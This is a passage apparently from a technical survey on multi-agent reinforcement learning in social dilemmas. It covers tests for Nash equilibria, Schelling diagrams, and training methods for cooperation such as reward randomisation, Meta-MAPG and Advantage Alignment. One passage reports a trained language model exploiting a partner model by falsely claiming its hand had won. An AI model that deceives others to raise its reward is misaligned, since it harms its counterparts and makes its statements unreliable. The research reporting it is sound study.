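Slow learning can produce a false loop. If each stage is too short, the agents lag behind the changing reward in both directions, even when only one outcome is stable. Repeating the sweep with longer stages helps, because a gap caused by lag should shrink quickly. Random fluctuations can instead hide a real loop. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) relates how long learners stay in an equilibrium to the size of their fluctuations and the height of the barrier they must cross to leave. With noisy updates and long stages,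 agents may cross the barrier in both directions, and the two curves may merge.

The exploration rate should also be the same at each value of s, whether s is falling or rising. If exploration declines throughout training, as it often does, agents explore less while s rises than they did while it fell. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) studied a smooth version of Q-learning and showed that the outcome depends on the whole path of the exploration rate, not just its final value. A tiny change in the rate can make an equilibrium disappear and send the agents to another one. The paper also proves that a period of exploration can raise or lower the agents' eventual payoffs by any factor, depending on the game.

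Even a real loop does not prove that the worse outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the mushroom environment, for example, a two-way sweep could show a gap even though the incentives favour green mushrooms throughout.

An experimenter interested in only one value of s can skip the full sweep and train two sets of groups at that value for the same number of episodes, one set starting from selfish policies and the other from cooperative ones.

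### Retraining one agent while the others stay fixed

The most direct check for a Nash equilibrium is to freeze every policy except one and retrain that agent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) points out that the frozen players' actions then amount to random events in the environment, so any single-agent algorithm can do the retraining. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses the same idea to estimate exploitability in large games.

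The agent's gain has to be measured in the mixed reward, at the value of s used in training. At s = 0.5, an agent that learns to overharvest may earn more apples but receive a lower mixed reward because its partners lose so many, so its extra apples would not be evidence against an equilibrium.

If an agent trained against the others' frozen policies gains clearly more than the evaluation noise, this proves that the group was not at a Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind for two-player competitive games. New PPO agents trained against frozen policies from several algorithms eventually won more than half their games against every one, so none of the algorithms had come close to an equilibrium. Checking whether the policies had stopped changing would not have revealed this, because policies can stop changing without having reached a Nash equilibrium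 (*Learning in Mean Field Games*, 2022).

If the retrained agent gains nothing, the result is much weaker evidence, because the group may be at an equilibrium or the agent may have failed to find a better policy for the same reason it failed the first time. The Diplomacy paper states that training gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. In small games a computer can calculate the best reply exactly, as *NashPG* (2025) does for two simple forms of poker, so a gain of zero establishes an equilibrium. For larger games, *NashPG* trains a newly initialised PPO agent against the fixed policy.

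One experiment is to freeze an agent's partners and train the agent against them twice, starting once from its existing policy and once from a new one. If the existing policy does not improve but the new one ends up with a higher reward, the existing policy was probably stuck at a local optimum or changing too slowly to notice. If the existing policy does improve, the obstacle may have been that its partners kept changing. A control group in which all agents keep learning for the same number of episodes would show whether more training alone was enough.

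Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game described earlier, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low reasoning effort. In three seeds, the learner's reward rose while the larger model's fell. The learner began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. It sometimes stated falsely that its hand had won and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

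They then trained new agents against frozen agents that had learned reciprocity through Advantage Alignment. In eight seeds, the new agents found no way to exploit these partners and gained by learning to cooperate. The agent facing GPT-OSS-120B had instead gained by taking more, so its partner's earlier generosity was not an equilibrium. The two experiments show why it matters how an agent gains, as well as how much.

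This is strong evidence that reciprocity makes cooperation worthwhile for that learner, but a more capable one might still find an exploit. GPT-OSS-120B had not been trained in the game either, so the first experiment tests an existing policy rather than the end result of multi-agent training.

One version of the test needs no new training. The mean-field survey describes checking an agent's policy against a finite set of alternatives, such as its own earlier versions. An experimenter can also replace one agent's policy with policies from other runs. Piche and colleagues played their trained agents against each other, so their results allow this check for three kinds of policy. Each row gives a policy's average reward per round against the partner named at the top of each column.

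| Policy | Greedy partner | Cooperative partner | Reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (individual reward) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative (summed rewards) | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal (Advantage Alignment) | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

A greedy policy earns the most against a greedy partner, and a reciprocal policy earns the most against a reciprocal partner, so mutual greed and mutual reciprocity would both be equilibria at s = 1 if agents could choose only among these three policies. Mutual unconditional cooperation would not be an equilibrium, although an agent that abandoned it would gain only 0.7.

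By the same numbers, an agent choosing between greed and reciprocity does better with reciprocity if more than about one partner in ten is reciprocal. The risk of meeting a greedy partner is therefore a poor explanation for the two Advantage Alignment seeds that ended up greedy, and a technical failure looks more likely. The one-in-ten figure is uncertain because the averages for reciprocal agents include those two seeds.

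Changing one agent at a time cannot detect improvements that need several agents. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, which needs at least three cleaners, an agent that starts cleaning alone gains nothing, however long it trains. The test would correctly show no gain, but greed would only partly explain that result. Replacing two of the frozen agents with trained cleaners and retraining a third would show whether cleaning is worthwhile with enough help.

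### Mixing cooperators and defectors

A Schelling diagram extends the replacement test to groups of any size. The experimenter takes one set of policies that cooperate and another that defect, forms groups with every possible number of cooperators, and measures the reward each kind receives. The diagram plots the reward from cooperating and the reward from defecting, each against the number of other agents that cooperate.

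Reading it means comparing the curves at the same number of cooperating partners. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains that there is pressure towards fewer cooperators where defecting earns more, and towards more cooperators where cooperating earns more. The game has fear if the defectors' curve is higher at the left edge, where no partner cooperates, and greed if it is higher at the right edge.

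For their diagrams, Willis and colleagues took defectors from a seed trained at s = 1 and cooperators from a seed trained at s*, and ran 225 episodes for each mixture. In Commons Harvest, the defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators left it. Defecting earned more whatever the others did, yet each additional cooperator raised the collective return. This prisoner's dilemma pattern supports the view that incentives caused the collapse of the larger groups.

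In Clean Up, both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but the cooperators started cleaning when pollution was lower. The collective return jumped when the number of cooperators went from one to two, because a single cleaner cannot reduce the pollution. Willis and colleagues also used a Schelling diagram to determine that incentives were not the cause in the mushroom environment.

Guo and colleagues drew diagrams for *SocialJax* with cooperators trained on the team reward and defectors trained on individual rewards. Clean Up had greed, as expected, but their results for Commons Harvest differed from those of Willis and colleagues. An agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but by cooperating if all the others cooperated. In the open version, a single defector hurt everyone badly by permanently emptying patches. In the version with two separate rooms, it took more than one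 defector to do that much harm.

One diagram therefore describes a prisoner's dilemma and the other something like a stag hunt, for two versions of the same environment. The two diagrams use different maps and different policies. Guo and colleagues' cooperators leave more apples in each patch, so a lone defector among them may destroy more of its own future harvest. A Schelling diagram depends on the policies used to draw it, so policies trained from different seeds could change which curve is higher. Drawing the diagram for several pairs of seeds would show how much the choice of seeds matters.

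The diagram can also predict the result of a sweep. For a given number of cooperating partners, let c be how much less a cooperator earns than a defector, and B how much its cooperation raises the others' combined reward. Cooperating gives the higher mixed reward when s is below B/(B + (n − 1)c), the threshold derived earlier. The lowest of these thresholds is an estimate of s* for that pair of policies.

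The greedy and cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split are an example with n = 2. With a cooperative partner, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 50.6 − 49.9 = 0.7 and raises the partner's by 49.9 − 17.5 = 32.4, so the threshold is 0.98. With a greedy partner, the agent loses 10 and the partner gains 23.1, so the threshold falls to 0.70. Giving away 2% of the reward would protect mutual cooperation, but selfish agents might need to give away 30% to have a reason to start cooperating. A sweep in both directions should find a gap between the two thresholds. If the sweep gave very different thresholds, the agents would probably be changing in ways that these two fixed policies do not capture, or failing to learn which behavior earns more reward.

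Averages over all cooperators can hide a division of labour. Du and colleagues note that the formal definitions behind these diagrams apply to symmetric games. Clean Up's rules are symmetric, but a trained group may contain a full-time cleaner that eats nothing, in which case the result depends on which agent the experimenter replaces.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) created cooperators and defectors without any training. Five copies of the language model GPT-6 Luna played versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. Their prompts differed only in whether they told the agent to care about the whole group or only about its own score. In the harvesting game, defectors scored higher whatever the number of cooperators. In the cleaning game, an agent with four cooperators scored higher by defecting than by cooperating, but a lone cooperator among defectors scored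 higher than an agent in a group of five defectors, because without any cleaning there were no apples.

The cleaning game thus has greed but no fear, like the game of chicken. If learning agents in this game settled into a state where nobody cleaned, selfish incentives could not explain it, because each agent would gain by starting to clean.

A diagram made from frozen policies may misclassify agents that adapt. In the same study, the researchers placed one Claude Opus 5.5 agent among four other language models, with each agent keeping notes from one trial to the next. In the cleaning game, the Claude agent continued to clean and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the harvesting game, it saw the others strip the patches and stopped leaving apples to regrow, but the diagram would still have counted it as a cooperator.

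### Matching results to causes

Replacing one agent and drawing a Schelling diagram need only existing policies, so they are sensible first experiments. Sweeps and retraining take far more compute. The table shows what to expect from a group that has stalled at a particular s. Its entries apply when the defectors in the diagram come from the stalled group, the cooperators come from a better run, and the experimenter calculates both curves with the mixed reward at that s. Several causes can operate at once, so a group may match more than one row.

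| Cause of the stall | Lowering s from selfish policies | Return at the original s after lowering and raising it | Retraining or replacing one agent | Schelling diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection is the only stable outcome | Rises once s is low enough | Falls back to the old level | No gain | Defectors earn more everywhere |
| Defection is one of two stable outcomes | Rises once s is low enough | Stays higher | No gain | Defectors earn more among defectors, cooperators among cooperators |
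| Agents do not connect a delayed reward with its cause | May rise, if sharing brings the reward sooner | May stay higher | Retraining may fail, but a policy from a better run gains | Cooperators earn more, even among defectors |
| Several agents must act together | Often stays flat | Stays higher if the agents found the joint action | No gain until enough partners cooperate | Curves nearly level at first, then a jump |
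| One agent's policy is at a local optimum | May stay flat | Depends on whether the agent escaped | More training of the old policy fails, but a new policy gains | Cooperators earn more among defectors |
| Learning is slow | Rises, but also rises if s stays fixed | Difference shrinks with longer stages | Gains, given enough time | Cooperators earn more among defectors |
| Shared rewards are too noisy | May fall as s approaches 1/n | May be higher if skills learned at another s persist | A policy trained with less sharing may gain | Depends on the policies chosen |

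## Training methods that help agents reach better outcomes

Lowering self-interest, s, far enough can remove a bad equilibrium. But a designer may not be free to change the agents' rewards permanently, and lowering s does little to help agents that never find the better behaviour. Other methods change the rewards for only part of training, account for how the other agents learn, correct credit assignment, or give each agent its own weights.

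### Changing the game and changing it back

Yasir and colleagues got their agents to hunt by first training them without any reward for plants, then restoring that reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) had already described a general method based on this idea in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. They train agents in many altered versions of a game, pick the pair that does best in the original game, and continue training that pair in the original game.

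Tang and colleagues start from a stag hunt with a severe penalty for hunting alone. Hunting together earns each agent 4, and hunting alone earns −10. Foraging earns 3 if the partner hunts and 1 if it forages too. An agent therefore does better by hunting only if its partner hunts with a probability above p* = 11/12. If both agents start below p*, both drift towards foraging. When starting probabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one agent starts above p* is 1 − (11/12)², or 16%. They prove that this is an upper bound on the chance that policy gradient leads the agents to hunt together. With small steps, the chance is only 1.4%, because the average of the two starting probabilities has to exceed p*. When they trained PPO agents on games with penalties from 5 to 100, with ten seeds each, the pairs rarely learned to hunt.

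The experimenter can also draw all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and train a new pair on each draw. In a quarter of the draws, hunting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the pair learns to hunt from any start. In another quarter, both outcomes are stable, and by symmetry half of those pairs end up hunting. Each draw therefore produces a pair of hunters with probability 3/8, although the published theorem uses 0.4, which seems slightly too high. Ten draws produce at least one such pair about 99% of the time. The penalty of 10 doesn't affect this figure because the agents don't train on it. Restarting ordinary training in the original game is far less efficient, because with small steps and a large penalty, the number of restarts needed grows roughly with the square of the penalty.

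In larger games, Tang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of events and randomise the weights. Their Monster-Hunt is a version of the stag-hunt grid world in which a monster chases the nearest agent. Each agent gains 5 points when they catch the monster together, gains 2 for an apple, and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. Some of the altered games removed this penalty or rewarded meeting the monster alone. Pairs trained in these games often learned to stand on the same square and wait for the monster. After more training with the original rewards, they met first and then walked towards the monster together, which is the best strategy. Ordinary policy gradient, policy gradient with shared rewards, and several methods designed to improve exploration all did much worse.

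The results in Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones, are useful for comparing reward randomisation with reward sharing. Two agents can trap fast-moving prey together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. In a version without any penalty for losing mass, the mean rewards were:

| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Original rewards, as many parallel pairs as the randomised method | 3.3 |
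| Team reward, no bonus for eating the partner | 5.1 |
| Individual reward, no bonus for eating the partner | 6.0 |
| Best randomised pair after more training in the original game | 8.9 |

Removing the temptation to eat the partner helped more when each agent kept its own reward than when the two shared a reward. The final stage of training brought another large gain. The agents took turns splitting off part of their own mass for the other to eat, which benefits both when lost mass isn't penalised. In the standard version, which penalises lost mass, the gain over ordinary training was much smaller, from 3.8 to 4.3. All these experiments used three seeds.

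The method requires a population of training runs, a reward that breaks down into a few known events, and a score for choosing the best pair. It also requires that the better outcome be stable in the original game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with individual rewards, training in an altered game could easily produce two cooperators, but further training in the original game would turn them back into defectors.

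### Accounting for how the partner learns

Independent learners do not account for how their own behaviour affects what a partner learns next. Meta-MAPG does this by estimating how a small change in an agent's current policy would affect its return after all the agents have made several learning updates.

The gradient has three terms. The first is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the own-learning term, accounts for how a change to the agent's policy affects its own later updates. The third, the peer-learning term, accounts for how that change affects the other agents' updates.

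A simplified version with one update of look-ahead shows how the peer-learning term works. In the worked game at s = 0.7, let x be an agent's probability of cooperating and y its partner's. The agent's ordinary gradient is y − 0.5. The partner's is x − 0.5, so with a learning rate of η, its next update adds η(x − 0.5) to y. Raising x a little therefore raises the partner's next y by η times as much. Each unit of y is worth 1.5 + x to the agent, so the corrected gradient is

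(y − 0.5) + η(1.5 + x).

If both agents start with the same probability and η is 0.1, this changes sign at 32% rather than 50%. All pairs that start between those values now learn to cooperate instead of defecting.

The same example shows why only the peer-learning term matters at an equilibrium. When both agents cooperate exactly half the time, neither can gain by changing its own policy. Changes to an agent's own later policy therefore have no first-order effect on its reward, so the own-learning term is zero. But each agent would still gain if its partner cooperated more, and it can bring this about by cooperating more itself. The peer-learning term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which pushes both agents towards cooperation.

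Shcherbinin and colleagues tested each term separately on the same 100 seeds. The table shows the share of runs that ended in cooperation.

| Update | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference by itself. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the 95% interval for Meta-MAPG (28% to 47%) is well above the interval for ordinary policy gradient. The 5-point gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

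In the stag hunt, increasing the correction's weight from 0 to 5 raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 30% to 63%.

The correction helps only if it points towards the better equilibrium, which it usually did in the stag hunt. Shcherbinin and colleagues compared the direction of the first correction with the direction of mutual cooperation at 441 starting points. The average similarity was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They could not make the same check in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because a policy there has too many dimensions to map in this way. The correction is not guaranteed to point towards the better equilibrium in other games.

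Leaving the correction on also shifts the point where learning stops, because the peer-learning term is not zero at an equilibrium. Agents may therefore settle near an equilibrium of the original game rather than at one. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest switching the correction off, suddenly or gradually, once the agents have entered the basin of attraction of the desired equilibrium. Ordinary policy gradient then brings them to that equilibrium.

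In a stag hunt with 80 seeds, 42.5% of runs cooperated when the correction was switched off during training, 41.25% when it was left on, and 31.25% without it. Switching it off made no measurable difference compared with leaving it on, so the argument for doing so is only theoretical so far. Switching it off can also fail if the agents haven't reached the basin by then. This may have happened in the Overcooked trials, where none of the 25 runs with a fixed switching time succeeded.

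Methods of this kind usually need access to the other agents' policies or gradients, which is realistic when one developer trains all the agents. They also need derivatives of one agent's update with respect to another agent's parameters. Piche and colleagues note that the computation for LOLA, an earlier method in the same family, grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

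### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment gets a similar effect without differentiating through the partner's update. Its derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose actions in proportion to how well they pay, which leaves a simple change to the credit that each action receives. If A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two agents' advantages in round t, the first agent's action in that round gets the credit

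A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × (the sum of γ^(t − k) A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, this is ordinary training.

The sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with more weight on recent rounds. The added term reinforces actions that help the partner if the game has gone well and discourages them if it has gone badly, so in the second case the agent learns to withdraw its help.

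Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the only earlier round had an advantage of 2 for the agent, cooperating gets a credit of −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.43. If that round had an advantage of −2 instead, the credit is −3.43. Without the added term, the credit would be −1 in both cases, and the agent would learn to defect.

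Piche and colleagues tested the term's contribution by removing only that term, with three seeds. In their iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation yields 3 per round and mutual defection yields 1, the average payoff fell from 2.96 to 1.0. In a game where players divide hats, books and balls whose values both can see, the average payoff fell from 111 to 83, close to the 82.5 that greedy agents receive.

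The full method also makes each agent play about half of its games against earlier versions of itself. Without these earlier opponents, the average payoff in the dividing game was 83, the same as without the added term. Playing against earlier versions was not enough alone, since agents trained without the added term also did this and still became greedy.

The trained agents protected themselves fairly well. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to a partner that always defected. In the dividing game, they earned 82 against a greedy partner that earned 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator in their place earned 68. Although they reciprocated, they also took advantage of unconditional cooperators in the dividing game, earning 134 to their partners' 103.

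Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two dividing games. Training seems worthwhile mainly when it is unclear what counts as cooperating.

The added term requires almost no extra computation. Training one seed took about 6 hours on one H100 GPU for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split, the same as ordinary training. The main requirement is access to the other agent's advantages, and hence its rewards, during training. Once trained, the agent uses only its own observations.

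The method also needs tuning for each game. Piche and colleagues used a β of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the dividing game and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, agents still become greedy. If it is too large, agents can increase the added term by doing badly, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Even with tuned settings, two of the eight seeds in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents.

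### Correcting credit for a hidden gift

In Malenfant and Richards's key-and-door task, the reward for dropping the key changes throughout training because it depends on how well the partner has learned to use the key.

Their correction first splits an agent's expected return into the reward for its own door and the collective reward for both. The collective reward depends on the partner's policy, so they estimate how it will change as the partner learns, assuming that the partner also uses policy gradient. The resulting term is the gradient of the collective part of the return divided by the average log-probability of the partner's final action. This average is close to zero when the partner is nearly certain what to do.

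An agent would need its partner's policy to calculate this. But the two agents have the same task and the same best policy, so Malenfant and Richards also tried a version, which they call self-correction, that uses the agent's own policy instead.

The derivation is fairly loose. It covers only successful episodes and assumes that two quantities are independent, though they may well not be. It also equates the average log-probability with the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness. The average log-probability is in fact the negative of the entropy, so the sign of the correction is unclear from the published formula. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

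In these experiments, all agents received their own last action as an input. With up to 26,000 episodes of training, agents with and without the correction all reached fairly high success rates. Self-correction reduced the variation in success the most, and the version that used the partner's policy reduced it less. Malenfant and Richards suspect that considering two policies adds noise. Rewarding agents for keeping their policies random, a common way to stabilise learning, reduced the variation only at the start.

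Two tuned versions of LOLA reached a similar median success rate by the end of training, but their results varied more. Over all of training, their median success rate was lower than that of plain policy gradient.

An agent can use self-correction without any information about its partner's policy, but its reward must split into known individual and collective parts. Many environments don't have such a reward. In Clean Up, for example, every apple is an individual reward, and the benefit of cleaning comes only through other agents' apples. Self-correction has also been tested only on plain policy gradient, so it may not help the PPO-based methods that failed at this task.

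### Different weights for different agents

Agents in a group don't all need to train on the same mixture of rewards, since one prosocial agent can be enough to get a pair to hunt. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an exact example in which giving agents different weights works better than any shared setting. Their weights apply to several objectives, rather than to an agent's own reward and other agents' rewards, so they are not values of s.

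Two agents each choose a position on a line, with some random variation. The team does best if the first agent's average position is 1/2 and the second's is −1/2. Each agent trains on the team reward plus a weighted mixture of two guiding rewards, one for being near 1 and one for being near −1.

| Weight on being near 1 (first agent, second agent) | Where learning ends | Team return |
|---|---|---|
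| 1/2, 1/2 (the best shared weights) | 1/4, −1/4 | −1.5625 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, −1/2 | −1.5 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 | −1.75 |

With equal weights, the guiding rewards pull both agents towards the middle, and they end up too close together. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 cancel this pull exactly and produce the best possible team return. Swapping these two weights between the agents is worse than using equal weights, so unequal weights help only if they match the agents' roles.

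This game has only one equilibrium for each choice of weights, and learning reaches it from any starting point if the steps are small enough. The weights therefore improve the outcome by moving the equilibrium, whereas Meta-MAPG mainly changes which of several equilibria the agents reach.

In practice, nobody knows the right weights in advance, so Wang and colleagues train a second network to choose each agent's weights from what the agent observes. This network learns from the team's success, with a small bonus for giving agents different weights. In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, their method succeeded 100% of the time across three seeds, compared with 80% for MAPPO with fixed equal weights and 27% for independent PPO. Making the bonus too large slowed learning.

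The gains were smaller in a simulated road junction, where a version of the method got 69.6% of cars through without a crash, compared with 68.6% for the single-agent algorithm it was based on. With an extra term to keep the cars' weights apart, the collision rate fell from 32% to 23%, but so did the number of cars that got through per hour, from 1,674 to 1,192.

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns the weights from their effects. The agents update their policies with the current weights and play again. The algorithm then shifts each agent's weights in the direction that would have made the update better for the team.

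They tested this on four tasks that trade performance against energy use, and scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it found. Their best version scored between 0.4% and 1.6% higher than the same kind of training without learned weights. In three of the four tasks, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores without learned weights. Estimating each agent's contribution to each objective separately, a form of credit assignment, raised the score more in all four tasks. In one task it raised the score by about 10%, and learning the weights then added less than 1%.

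All the agents in both studies ultimately serve the same team objective. Neither study tests whether learned weights would help in Clean Up, where a group might do best with a few highly prosocial cleaners.

### Equal outcomes among unequal agents

Some methods set an agent's training reward by comparing its earnings with those of others. Inequity aversion, for example, penalises an agent for earning either less or more than the others. This can encourage cooperation among identical agents, since a defector usually earns more than the agents it exploits. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can discourage cooperation when agents are unequal.

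In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose training also subtracts half the difference between the two payoffs from each agent's reward. When both cooperate, the second prisoner is five years worse off than the first. If the second defects instead, the gap narrows to two years, so its training reward rises by 2.5, rather than by 1 without the penalty. The first prisoner always has the higher payoff and does better by cooperating, because that narrows the gap. In the only equilibrium, the first cooperates and the second defects, which gives a total payoff of −8, compared with −7 for mutual cooperation.

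Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's reward with its own range of possible rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, both prisoners get 0.67 from mutual cooperation and 0.33 from mutual defection, and the five extra years no longer affect the comparison. With the same penalty applied on this scale, exploiting a cooperator yields 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, which makes the corrected game a stag hunt.

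They also put more weight on fairness for agents with more influence on the environment and replace information about everyone's rewards with local feedback. In their unequal versions of standard environments, agents learned to cooperate faster with these changes than with the existing methods. But the designer has to know or estimate each agent's range of rewards.

The mixed reward doesn't have this particular problem. Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs doesn't change either agent's gain from defecting. In this example, both agents do better by cooperating whenever s is below 2/3, with or without the previous conviction.

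### How far the guarantees go

These methods can make a good outcome more likely, but none guarantees it. The 99% figure for reward randomisation applies to a two-action stag hunt. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that Meta-MAPG's correction enlarges the region from which learning provably reaches the chosen equilibrium, if the correction points towards that equilibrium. They also prove that agents converge after the correction is switched off, if they are already close enough to the equilibrium. With neural networks, an experimenter has no practical way to check either condition in advance.

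The theory of Wang and colleagues is also local. It shows that agents can stay near an equilibrium as their weights change slowly, but not that they started near a good one. Piche and colleagues tested the robustness of Advantage Alignment against greedy and learning opponents but offer no worst-case guarantee.

When a single developer trains all the agents, it makes sense to combine any of these methods with running several seeds and keeping the best run. If a method succeeds in 37% of independent runs, at least one of five runs will succeed 90% of the time. This does not help when separate developers each train one agent, because no one can choose the whole group.
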